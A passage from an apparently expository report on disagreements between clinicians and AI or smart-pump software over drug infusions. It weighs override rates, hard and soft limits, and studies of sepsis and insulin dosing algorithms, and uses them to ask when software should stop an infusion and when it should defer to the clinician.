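The SAM project on intensive care pumps likewise separates the transfer state, which concerns how control passes from the system to the clinician; the safe state, which concerns what the pump does for the patient when the system can no longer manage the treatment; and the re-engagement criteria, which determine when automatic control may resume. A design can get one of these right and another wrong. For instance, a pump might hold a sensible rate after losing its glucose sensor but sound an alarm from which the nurse can't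 tell what has happened.

Resuming automatic control safely is easy to neglect because the problem can seem to be over once the signal returns. Suppose a nurse gives a patient extra insulin by hand while the controller is off. If the controller resumes with no record of that dose, it may respond to a high glucose reading by giving more insulin before the first dose has taken full effect. FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that limits on the total dose still hold when automatic control resumes.

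## What a disagreement is and whose judgement it should favour

How much harm a stop can do depends on the drug. Whether that risk is worth taking also depends on how likely the clinician is to be wrong, which varies with what the disagreement is about. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use "disagreement" for any case where an AI system's output differs from the course of action the clinician prefers. They add that using the word does not imply that the system is an agent with beliefs. Their definition is a convenient starting point, but with infusions it covers at least six situations that call for different responses.

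### Six situations that can look the same to a pump

The simplest disagreement is a programming slip, such as the misplaced decimal point in the earlier norepinephrine example. Neither the nurse nor the software's designers would want the dose on the screen. A specific prompt, such as "ten times the current dose", helps by making the error obvious before any drug flows. A nurse can more easily confirm a vague "dose high, continue?" without noticing the mistake.

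A dispute about a measurement concerns the patient's present condition. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes how software working from an incomplete electronic record of a patient's fluids may recommend more fluid, even though the clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Someone then has to examine the patient or repeat the measurement, because there is little point in arguing about the dose until the patient's condition is clear.

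The clinician and the software may also agree on every reading but make different predictions. For example, a model may predict that more propofol will push a patient's blood pressure too low, while the anaesthetist expects it to stay high enough. The relevant evidence is how accurate each has been with similar patients. If the drug acts quickly, a small increase followed by a new reading can settle the disagreement within minutes.

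When a clinician and the system disagree about the treatment goal, the dose may be wrong for the patient even if the readings and the forecast are right. For example, a controller that aims for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg will lower the norepinephrine when the pressure is 75, but the doctor may want 75 because the patient has had high blood pressure for years. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that 65 is the traditional threshold in sepsis, but that a single target for everyone increasingly looks inappropriate. The clinician should choose the target, with the patient where possible, and then change it in the software, because overriding one dose at a time would leave the wrong target in place.

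Other disputes are about whether a clinician may depart from a guideline. Sepsis care has traditionally started with at least 30 mL of fluid per kg, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient. A doctor may want to give half of that to a patient with heart failure. The doctor could be right about the patient and still need approval to depart from the hospital's protocol. The hospital has to decide beforehand who can give that approval and make sure staff can reach them at night. Software can check for the approval and record the reason, but it can't determine from a stored limit whether this patient is an exception.

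Finally, an apparent conflict with the software may be a conflict between two clinicians. Suppose a surgeon wants to restart heparin six hours after an operation, but the intensive care doctor has told the nurse to leave it off because the wound is still bleeding. The pump receives only the last instruction entered. If its software blocks the restart, one doctor prevails without speaking to the other. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a literature review, notes that two equally experienced doctors who disagree learn to explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's blind spots. The software should prompt that conversation and leave the decision to whoever is in charge of the patient.

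In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) use three imaginary breast cancer patients to draw related distinctions for diagnosis. The doctor writes down the wrong treatment history for the first patient, which they call a mistake. For the second, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer, which is a malfunction. For the third, the software finds early cancer and the doctor finds none, but the doctor can see how the software reached its result and is not certain enough to dismiss it. They call only this last case a "meaningful disagreement". With a mistake or a malfunction, the task is to find the error and side with the doctor or the software, whichever did not make it, but a meaningful disagreement may involve no such error.

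The number on a pump's screen doesn't show which situation has arisen. A short list of override reasons, such as "new target", "reading is wrong" or "senior doctor approved", could help to distinguish these situations, as long as busy staff don't just pick the first one on the list.

### When stopping does less harm than continuing

Suppose the software has flagged an infusion, the clinician has insisted on it, and the system can only stop it or let it run. Let p be the chance that the infusion is wrong once the clinician has insisted. Let Hc be the harm of continuing a wrong infusion and Hs the harm of stopping a right one, on the same scale. If continuing does harm only when the infusion is wrong, and stopping only when it is right, then on average:

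harm of continuing = p × Hc

harm of stopping = (1 − p) × Hs

Stopping is better when (1 − p) × Hs is smaller than p × Hc. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule that stopping beats continuing when:

p > Hs ÷ (Hs + Hc)

The harms in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Infusion | Harm of stopping a right infusion (Hs) | Harm of continuing a wrong one (Hc) | Stop if p is above |
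|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid | 1 | 50 | 1 ÷ 51, about 2% |
| Vasopressor | 50 | 10 | 50 ÷ 60, about 83% |

A mistaken pause of an opioid usually means some pain, while a missed overdose can kill. With these numbers, a one-in-fifty chance that the opioid infusion is wrong justifies a pause. The system should stop the vasopressor only if the chance that the infusion is wrong is still above 83% after the clinician has insisted on it. The thresholds differ only because the harms differ, and the rule does not assume that clinicians judge one drug better than the other.

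### What a clinician's insistence is worth

Suppose software flags 1,000 infusions, of which 50 are wrong. Before a clinician responds, each flagged infusion has a 5% chance of being wrong. How much a clinician's insistence on an infusion should change that figure depends on how well clinicians can tell right infusions from wrong ones.

| How clinicians respond | Right infusions they insist on | Wrong infusions they insist on | p after insistence |
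|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones | 855 | 10 | 10 ÷ 865, about 1.2% |
| Insist on 96% of both | 912 | 48 | 48 ÷ 960, exactly 5% |

For the opioid, the right action depends on how selective clinicians are about when they insist. If they are selective, p falls to 1.2%, below the 2% threshold, and the infusion should continue. If they insist on nearly everything, p stays at 5% and the system should pause the infusion. The vasopressor should keep running in both cases because both values are far below its 83% threshold.

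The general form is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

odds of wrong after insistence = odds before × (share of wrong infusions insisted on ÷ share of right infusions insisted on)

With selective clinicians, the fraction in brackets is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 0.22, so insistence cuts the odds by more than three quarters. With clinicians who insist 96% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and insistence doesn't change the odds. A senior doctor who insists after every warning therefore provides less information than a junior one who sometimes reconsiders.

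How much weight a clinician's insistence deserves also depends on the type of disagreement. A nurse who confirms a mistaken entry by reflex adds no information. A doctor who insists because she has chosen a higher blood pressure target supplies the fact that the software lacked, and that should settle the disagreement in her favour. If a pressure sensor has slipped and both the doctor and the software rely on it, they can make the same error, so even their agreement is weak evidence that the dose is right.

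### What the rule leaves out

The harms are hard to estimate, and the answer can depend heavily on them. If continuing a wrong opioid infusion had a harm of 10 instead of 50, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9%, and even the unselective clinicians' infusions should continue. Such a difference is realistic, because slowed breathing is far less dangerous for a patient on a ventilator than for one breathing unaided on a ward at night, and an error does less harm if a nurse is about to check the patient.

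An average value of p can also mislead. The Bogotá pumps blocked noradrenaline entries of 280 and 0.9 micrograms per kg per minute, and the first was far more likely to be an error. Software that treats every breach of a limit alike ignores this difference.

The rule's greatest weakness is that it compares only two options. In the earlier example of a tenfold jump in norepinephrine, suppose that keeping the old rate has a harm of 5 if the nurse intended the jump and none if the entry was a slip. By the same arithmetic, keeping the old rate is better than running the new one when p is above 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or 33%. It is also better than stopping at any value of p, because the patient needs at least the old dose in either case. Designers therefore shouldn't treat 83% as a level of certainty at which vasopressor software may stop the drug, because a better option is usually available at much lower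 levels of certainty.

### The AI Clinician

How much weight the software's judgement deserves depends on how good its doses are. Researchers have studied this most closely in sepsis, starting with the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states. The program then learned which doses of fluid and vasopressor to recommend in each state.

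*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that, in the fifth of the data the developers kept back for testing, patients died less often when their doctors' doses matched the program's. It concludes that such dosing exceeds the lifetime experience of human clinicians "by many-fold", but the result cannot support so strong a claim. The doctors had treated these patients without seeing the program's advice, and a match may simply indicate an easier case. A patient who needs little of the drug gets a low dose, which the program also recommends, and survives, whereas a doctor may give a dying patient far more than the program would recommend.

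According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare (2026)*, the core difficulty of the field is that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons the record only partly captures. The paper also argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. By that standard, software that stops a vasopressor needs much better evidence than software that displays a suggestion.

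Good average results can also hide dangerous individual recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore assessed the AI Clinician's safety separately, using four clinical hazards they defined for sepsis resuscitation.

### How doctors respond to doses from an AI

Nagendran and colleagues tested how much such recommendations change what doctors prescribe. They had 86 intensive care doctors use a computer to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most. Compared with no advice, the AI dose shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour of fluid and 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute of vasopressor. Seeing other doctors' doses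 had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

The explanations made no substantial difference, and doctors who called them useful were no more likely to follow the advice. Since there was no agreed correct dose, the experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether it improved their decisions.

A later experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), included plainly dangerous advice. It put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor made an assessment, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and each doctor saw four safe ones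 and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, but that figure also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

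These percentages can replace the invented ones in a similar calculation, with the doctor now objecting to the system's dose. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, so about 59% of the objections concerned an unsafe dose. If only 5% of a real system's doses were unsafe and doctors objected at the same rates, then in every 1,000 doses they would object to about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones. Only 13% of their objections would concern an unsafe dose, and 8 or 9 unsafe doses would pass without objection.

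This doesn't mean the system should ignore the doctor in the other 87% of cases. "Safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and the doctor may have had a good alternative, in which case letting the doctor prevail would do little harm. The 83% is also probably optimistic for ordinary practice, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. The doctor's decision stayed the same in 95% of cases, but two junior doctors gave way and accepted a dose they had been right to reject. Before they saw any advice, the doctors prescribed widely different doses for the same patient, so there was no single clinical judgement for the system to disagree with.

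### When to add a second vasopressor

Doctors may add the drug vasopressin when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to find the best time to start vasopressin. They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the rest, according to a summary from the European intensive care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

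The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%, according to a summary by Lesnick for JournalFeed. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours into shock instead of 5, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kg per minute. After statistical adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower for patients whose treatment had matched the model's advice.

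This is again an association in past records. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*. Those trials did not test the model's rule for when to start the drug, so the rule could still be right. The intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah concludes in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

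The gap between 87% and 31% means the model's recommendation differed from the doctors' decision about whether to give the drug at all in at least 56% of patients. A pump that enforced the model's recommendation would therefore overrule doctors for more than half of patients, without a trial showing that patients benefit.

### Advice in difficult cases

Disagreements probably cluster in difficult cases, where the software may be weakest. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined this with a different sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The model finds the 100 cases in its data most similar to each patient and recommends whichever of twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors had the lowest death rate among them.

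The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen. Overall, they estimated that its recommendations would lead to better outcomes than the doctors' actual decisions. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, where the estimates favoured the doctors but not by a statistically significant margin. Severe illness alone did not cause the drop. A good overall record therefore does not reliably show whether the doctor or the software is right when they disagree about a complex case.

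In late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real patients. Five sepsis specialists had rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest score. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and no advice in one case.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
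|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice, so the experiment doesn't establish that the AI helped. It provides stronger evidence against letting such a model act alone in these cases, because the model's single recommendation was optimal less than a third of the time, while unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment nearly half the time. But a suboptimal choice wasn't necessarily harmful, since the specialists considered several treatments in each case likely to help.

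Physicians did well with poor recommendations partly because they adapted them. Many accepted the suggested fluid but changed the vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, choices close to it were optimal far more often than choices further away. One participant spent longer on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But physicians also adopted the exact recommendation more often than they would have chosen it unaided, and they did not do this significantly less often when it was poor.

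A pump that offers only "continue" or "stop" doesn't let the clinician adapt the advice. If the screen shows the dose the software would have chosen, the clinician can choose a dose between that one and their own.

### Can software be a second opinion?

Philosophers have long asked how confident people should remain when an equally able judge of the same evidence disagrees with them. On the "equal weight" view, they should give the other judge's opinion as much weight as their own and become less confident. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply this view to diagnosis. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons. An AI system may be just as accurate, but it cannot defend its conclusion or respond to an objection, so Kempt and Nagel do not regard it as a peer. The doctor in charge has to either accept a result she cannot confirm or reject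 it without being able to explain why. They propose a "rule of disagreement". If the AI agrees with the doctor, no further step is necessary, and if its result deviates too far from hers, a second doctor gives an opinion.

Others put more weight on accuracy. Pozzi and colleagues trace a "deference approach" to writers such as Bjerring and Busch, who argue that, on purely epistemic grounds, a practitioner should align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. With infusions, however, acting on the software's judgement can do more harm on average even when the software is more likely to be right. Suppose half of all doubtful doses are wrong, the software judges 90% of them correctly, the clinician judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 18% of cases only the software is right, and in 8% only the clinician is, so when they disagree the software is right 69% of the time.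 That is more than enough to justify pausing the opioid in the earlier example, but less than the 83% that the stopping rule requires for the vasopressor.

Pozzi and colleagues criticise deferring to AI, routinely overruling it, and automatically seeking a second opinion. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The system's advice guards against the clot and the doctor's against bleeding. The doctor also knows from talking to the patient that they fear another bleed, and might reasonably settle on a shorter course of treatment, which neither side had proposed at first. Consulting a second doctor might cause a dangerous delay, or add a third recommendation that leaves the matter even less settled.

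They also object that the rule of disagreement treats agreement as safe, even though the doctor and the AI can both be wrong. This happened in the fentanyl overdoses at the English hospital trust, where the doctor and the pump both relied on the wrong concentration. A procedure that begins only when the two disagree would not have caught the error.

Kempt and colleagues would let the physician make the final decision, because only a person can take responsibility for the outcome. But they say the physician should give a reason for rejecting a reasonable recommendation, just as she would if it came from a colleague. This is sensible when there is time to think, but during a sudden fall in blood pressure she may have to stabilise the patient before explaining her decision.

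Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every disagreement, because the sources of disagreement vary too much. But a pump needs a default behaviour while staff resolve a disagreement, and its designers must choose it before they know who will disagree or why. The paper's argument is therefore best read as a case against using one default for all drugs and disputes. A second opinion might take half an hour to arrive. If the dispute is about stopping heparin, the pump can usually pause during that time, because heparin wears off slowly. A patient who depends on norepinephrine needs the infusion to keep running until the second doctor arrives.

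## Alerts and dose advice that clinicians can override

Hospitals have long used smart pumps with soft limits, which let the clinician make the final decision whether or not the pump waits for confirmation.

The argument for letting clinicians override alerts and dose advice assumes that their decision will usually be the better one, because they have information about the patient that the software lacks. It also assumes that a wrong warning does little harm, because the patient still gets the intended dose, and that clinicians will act on correct warnings. If all of this were true, warnings would prevent most dosing errors while doing almost no harm, and software would rarely need the power to refuse a dose or stop an infusion.

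### Information the pump lacks

Clinicians sometimes override alerts for good reasons that no pump can record. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 starts of continuous infusions in a 59-bed neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati between 2014 and 2016. Repeated warnings clustered around babies who needed far more than the normal dose, most often at the end of life, when doctors had greatly increased the babies' sedatives and painkillers. The staff knew that the aim had become comfort, but the pumps could not take this into account.

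*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the neonatal intensive care unit at Helsinki University Hospital tested limits for fentanyl, norepinephrine and other high-risk drugs. The team used only soft limits because a baby in intensive care may occasionally need more than the usual maximum.

But a clinician's knowledge of the patient justifies a dose only if the clinician meant to enter it. The Cincinnati pumps also blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum dose, and the most extreme entries were 7 to 29 times the maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The mistakes included misplaced decimal points, confusion between two drugs running at once, and attempts to give a single large dose through the continuous setting. In the other 5, nurses were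 probably setting a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing with drug in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour.

If the same proportion held for all 160, the hard limits stopped about 120 mistakes in three years, or about one for every 3,000 infusion starts. This estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 20, but most of the entries reviewed were not clinical judgements.

### What a wrong warning costs

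A single wrong warning takes a few seconds to dismiss, which is far less harmful than a mistaken pause of a vasopressor. The harm comes from the number of warnings. Mamdani and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care staff faced an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour from all devices. Infusion pumps produced 9.6% of them, or between four and five per patient per hour. Only 7.6% of the pump alarms pointed to a real problem, compared with 36.2% of alarms from all devices.

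Most pump alarms have nothing to do with the dose. In *Quantifying the Impact of Infusion Alerts and Alarms on Nursing Workflows*, Yu, Obuseh and DeLaurentis (2021) analysed logs from a smart pump system. According to Mamdani and colleagues' summary, there was an average of two operational alarms per infusion, such as those for a blocked line, but only one programming alert per 48 infusions. About 8% of the alarms took more than four minutes to resolve. Nurses have therefore already silenced many other alarms from the same pump by the time they get a dose warning.

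Alerts are also spread unevenly across patients, which averages don't show. In Cincinnati, only 4.3% of infusion starts set off an alert, a small burden compared with the 12 to 16 alarms an hour that nurses in such units hear from patient monitors. But in one month a single patient accounted for three quarters of the unit's alerts, including 412 for midazolam and 415 for hydromorphone, an opioid, or about 27 a day for the two drugs combined. A nurse who has correctly dismissed the same message all week is less likely to notice the one that follows a tenfold error. Melton and colleagues consider such patients at especially high risk of a missed error.

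### Errors that set off no warning

The Helsinki team tested whether pumps would warn clinicians of programming errors by deliberately entering some for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. They had set each soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. The 32 tests with normal doses set off no warnings, as intended.

| Error entered | Tests | Tests with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 2, 5 or 10 times too high | 96 | 70 (73%) |
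| Of these, 10 times too high | 32 | 32 (100%) |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 (24%) |

Limits miss errors that leave the dose within the permitted range. The soft limit for fentanyl was 2.2 micrograms per kg per hour. If a baby should receive 0.5 and someone enters 1.0 by mistake, the pump gives no warning, because other babies normally receive that much. It does warn at 2.5, five times the intended dose. When someone enters one drug's rate for another, the resulting dose often falls within the permitted range by chance.

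Some pumps partly close this gap with a single-step rate change alert, which appears when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage. This alert could catch the doubled fentanyl dose, but it also appears whenever a nurse intentionally makes a large change. The largest study of pump alerts suggests that this happens very often.

### How often clinicians override

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Clinicians overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override.

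| Kind of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden | Share of "good catches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Single-step rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

The total is about 33 alerts per 100 infusions run with the drug library. One infusion can produce many alerts, so fewer than a third of infusions may have set one off. The rate is far above the one in 48 that Yu and colleagues found. Neither figure describes smart pumps in general, because hospitals set their own limits and pumps offer different alerts.

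Souza and colleagues define a "good catch" as an alert after which someone changed the programming, and they report an average of one for every 34.5 infusions. They count every hard-limit event as a catch because the pump will not accept the entry. This includes cases where a nurse hits the limit while filling the tubing, or hits it and then bypasses the drug library to give the blocked dose. The 68% results partly from this definition. Without the hard-limit events, about 136,000 catches remain among 13.2 million library infusions, or one in 97.

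The data run from 2014 to 2020, so they were already years old when the paper was published in September 2026. All seven authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and the data came from a single pump platform. The hospitals had enrolled in a programme for analysing pump performance, so they may have maintained their libraries better than most. The data don't identify the drugs or show whether any particular override was right.

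### What a high override rate can mean

The override rate can't show whether clinicians act on correct warnings unless we also know which entries were wrong. Suppose a pump flags 1,000 entries and staff override 964 of the warnings, a rate of 96.4%. If only 36 flagged entries were wrong and staff corrected exactly those, they fixed every flagged error. If 100 were wrong and staff corrected only 36 of them, 64 errors reached patients.

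Poorly chosen limits explain some overrides. In Cincinnati, the pumps warned about morphine doses only 20% above the soft limit, and Melton and colleagues suggest that moving some limits slightly would remove many alerts. About a third of the unit's alerts were for doses below a soft minimum, and they think these alerts have little potential to prevent harm. For a vasopressor, though, a rate entered too low is an error worth catching. Souza and colleagues found very different alert and override rates among hospitals that used their drug libraries equally often, which also suggests that local settings affect these rates.

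Clinicians also override many warnings because the dose change that triggered them is part of the treatment. If a hospital sets the rate-change alert at 50%, a nurse who raises norepinephrine from 0.04 to 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute will set it off, although the patient may need the increase because their blood pressure is falling. The same increase from a dose of 0.20 is a change of only 20% and doesn't trigger the alert. An alert based on percentages is therefore most sensitive at low doses, where an increase of a given size matters least.

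The third explanation is habit. The share of alerts that Cincinnati nurses overrode rose from 71.4% in 2014 to 76.4% in 2016, and no significant change to the limits or hospital policy explains the rise. Melton and colleagues think the nurses may have become desensitised to the alerts, but they call the change small and want a longer study. For doses above the soft maximum, nurses overrode 79% of alerts and cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions. So the warnings changed what some nurses did, considerably more often than in Souza and colleagues' data.

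These explanations call for different remedies. A hospital can change a badly set limit or adapt the alert to expected titration, but clinicians who override out of habit need to see fewer useless alerts over a long period. To find out which explanation applies, the hospital has to compare a sample of overrides with the patients' records, as Melton and colleagues did for 20 hard-limit events.

The evidence that warnings reduce medication errors is weaker than counts of averted errors suggest. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research up to mid-2016 and reports that smart pumps are unlikely to reduce such errors, whether they have soft limits only or hard limits too. In uncontrolled studies, between 4.8% and 14% of soft alerts led someone to avert an error. One hospital programme cut errors by 73%,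 from 3.1 to 0.8 per 1,000 doses, but it introduced standard concentrations and new labels along with the pumps, so the pumps alone can't be credited with the reduction.

Most infusion errors are also minor. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps*, a review of the pharmacist's role, cites observational studies in Britain and the United States that found error rates of up to about 60%. In the recent studies, no more than 1.1% of the errors and discrepancies could have harmed the patient. Limits probably prevent the most harm in rare cases such as the 29-fold overdose, and studies that count all errors equally may not detect this benefit.

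### Hard limits and the way around them

A hard limit has a clear advantage over a warning for entries that no clinician could plausibly intend, because it works even if the nurse has stopped reading the screen. In a simulation in the 2020 review, nurses dealt correctly with 75% of dose errors beyond a hard limit when they used a smart pump, compared with 38% when they used a conventional one.

A hard limit becomes more difficult to justify as it approaches doses that clinicians use, as with the Bogotá hospital's blocked noradrenaline entry of 0.9. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues report that the hospital's fentanyl limit of 500 micrograms an hour blocked entries as low as 550. The hospital's log contains 735 blocks for midazolam and only 17 overrides of that drug's soft limits, whereas noradrenaline had 270 blocks and 648 overrides. Staff who wanted to give slightly more midazolam than usual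 may have been blocked when a warning would have been enough.

A nurse who meets a refusal can still give the dose in basic mode, outside the drug library. How often staff work this way varies enormously:

- about 4% of infusions in Souza and colleagues' data
- 13% in Cincinnati
- 34% in Bogotá
- between 2% and 38% in the studies that the 2020 review covers.

Staff sometimes choose basic mode for reasons other than escaping a limit. Cincinnati nurses said they used it because their library listed too few of the intravenous fluids they gave. But Melton and colleagues note that a nurse can also cancel an infusion after an alert and restart it in basic mode. The log then appears to show a prevented error, while the patient receives the blocked dose from a pump that can no longer check it. A hospital could look for this by searching its logs for basic-mode infusions that begin on the same pump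 within minutes of a hard-limit block.

A hard limit that is too tight can therefore leave a patient less protected than a soft one, because overriding a soft limit still keeps the infusion within the drug library. This is a good reason to reserve hard limits for doses far outside clinical practice and to make sure the library contains what staff need.

### Machine learning that flags unusual programming

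Better warnings would be rarer and more often right. Several companies have tried to produce them by comparing each entry with what clinicians usually do. Brusco (2021) reported on a study by the manufacturer Baxter and MedAware, an Israeli company that uses machine learning to look for medication errors. The companies used MedAware's software to search data on 3.8 million past infusions, from 20,542 Baxter pumps over ten months, for unusual doses and rates, uncommon concentrations, and patient weights outside the normal range.

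The software identified 44,819 outliers, or 1.2% of the infusions. Hard limits had caught 52% of them and soft limits 23%. The remaining quarter, around 11,000 entries, set off no alert because they fell within the hospital's limits. This fits the Helsinki tests, in which many wrong rates were within the drug library's limits.

But an unusual entry isn't necessarily a mistake. Brusco's report doesn't give the number of outliers that were mistakes, and the high doses for dying babies in Cincinnati would probably have counted as outliers too. The method can also miss mistakes. If staff on a ward routinely make the same one, it becomes part of the normal pattern and the software would not flag it.

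Baxter intended the work to support its next generation of dose-checking software, but in March 2026 Mamdani and colleagues still knew of no AI algorithm in smart pumps. One use of AI they suggest is to identify groups of patients who regularly need unusual doses, so that limits can be widened for them and narrowed for everyone else. They name opioids, insulin and heparin as suitable drugs. Separate limits could spare the Cincinnati nurses many of their alerts without removing protection from other babies, provided the pump can identify each patient's group.

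MedAware's published results come mainly from the earlier stage of prescribing. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, a paper on a similar method, summarises an evaluation by Segal and colleagues in which the system analysed 78,017 prescriptions and gave 282 alerts (0.4%). Doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions as a result, nearly one for every two alerts. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a scoping review, classes the evaluation as a single-centre study of a restricted group of patients.

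*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. The paper also describes a study at two Boston hospitals, where reviewers checked a random sample of MedAware's alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% to be clinically valid. The existing system would not have given 68.2% of the alerts.

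These results are much better than those in Souza and colleagues' data, where 3.6% of overridable pump alerts led to a change, but the prescribing software has two advantages. It can draw on the patient's record, which most pumps cannot, and it warns the doctor before treatment starts. A low number of alerts also doesn't show how many errors the software missed. The results make it plausible that clinicians pay attention to warnings that are usually right, but they don't show that a nurse changing a vasopressor dose in an emergency would do the same.

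### Software that calculates the dose

Advice can also come before the clinician chooses a dose. This suits the hourly insulin calculation described in the first section, since the nurse is following a protocol and usually has no special knowledge to add to the arithmetic. Rosen, Romig and colleagues (2021), in *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management*, tested such software with 20 critical care nurses at Johns Hopkins. The software retrieved the glucose readings and current rate from the patient's record and calculated a new rate, which the nurse could accept or modify and then had to confirm at the pump.

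Each nurse worked through six simulated cases with the software and six by hand. The nurses made no dose errors in the 120 cases with the software. They made 20 in the 120 manual cases, even though they had no other patients to distract them and knew the researchers were watching. Twelve of the errors set the rate too low, by up to 4 units an hour, and eight set it too high, by up to 2. Among these 20 errors, six changed the rate in the wrong direction, and two stopped or paused an infusion that should have continued. The software also cut the average time from 83 seconds to 54.

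The experiment left out the second nurse who normally checks the calculation, so it doesn't show that the software is safer than the full manual routine. It also excluded cases that would require the nurse to pause the infusion or depart from the protocol. Any difference from the protocol's rate counted as an error. The software always supplied that rate, so accepting its advice always counted as correct, and the experiment couldn't test whether the nurses would reject a bad recommendation.

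*Insulin infusions*, a September 2026 article by Behrends, describes the first test with real patients of a newer calculator, built by the clinical software developer Gurkan Camok at Anadolu Medical Center in Türkiye. The calculator recommends whether to keep, change, pause or stop the infusion, but it is not connected to the pump. Two endocrinologists independently worked out the rate that the hospital's protocol required for each of 120 patients, and they agreed every time. The calculator's rate matched theirs in all 120 cases, while the nurses' manual rate matched in 35. When the nurses differed, they usually set the rate too high.

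The comparison was biased towards the calculator because nurses had worked out their rates during ordinary care, whereas the same values were entered into the calculator the next day, away from the ward. Camok built the tool and led the study, which has not yet passed peer review. The discrepancies did not demonstrably hurt anyone, as no patient's glucose was below 70 or above 180 mg/dL at the next check after the manual rate. The study therefore shows that software follows this protocol more accurately than nurses do, but not that patients fare better.

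The hospital has used the tool routinely since January 2026 and has kept its second-person check for insulin. Camok gives a good reason for keeping the check, which is that software cannot determine whether a glucose measurement is technically valid. If someone draws blood from a line that is also carrying glucose, the reading will be falsely high, and the calculator will produce a dangerous dose of insulin even though its arithmetic is correct. A nurse at the bedside can see where the sample came from, but may be less inclined to question the result after months in which the arithmetic has always been right.

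## Systems that pause an infusion by themselves

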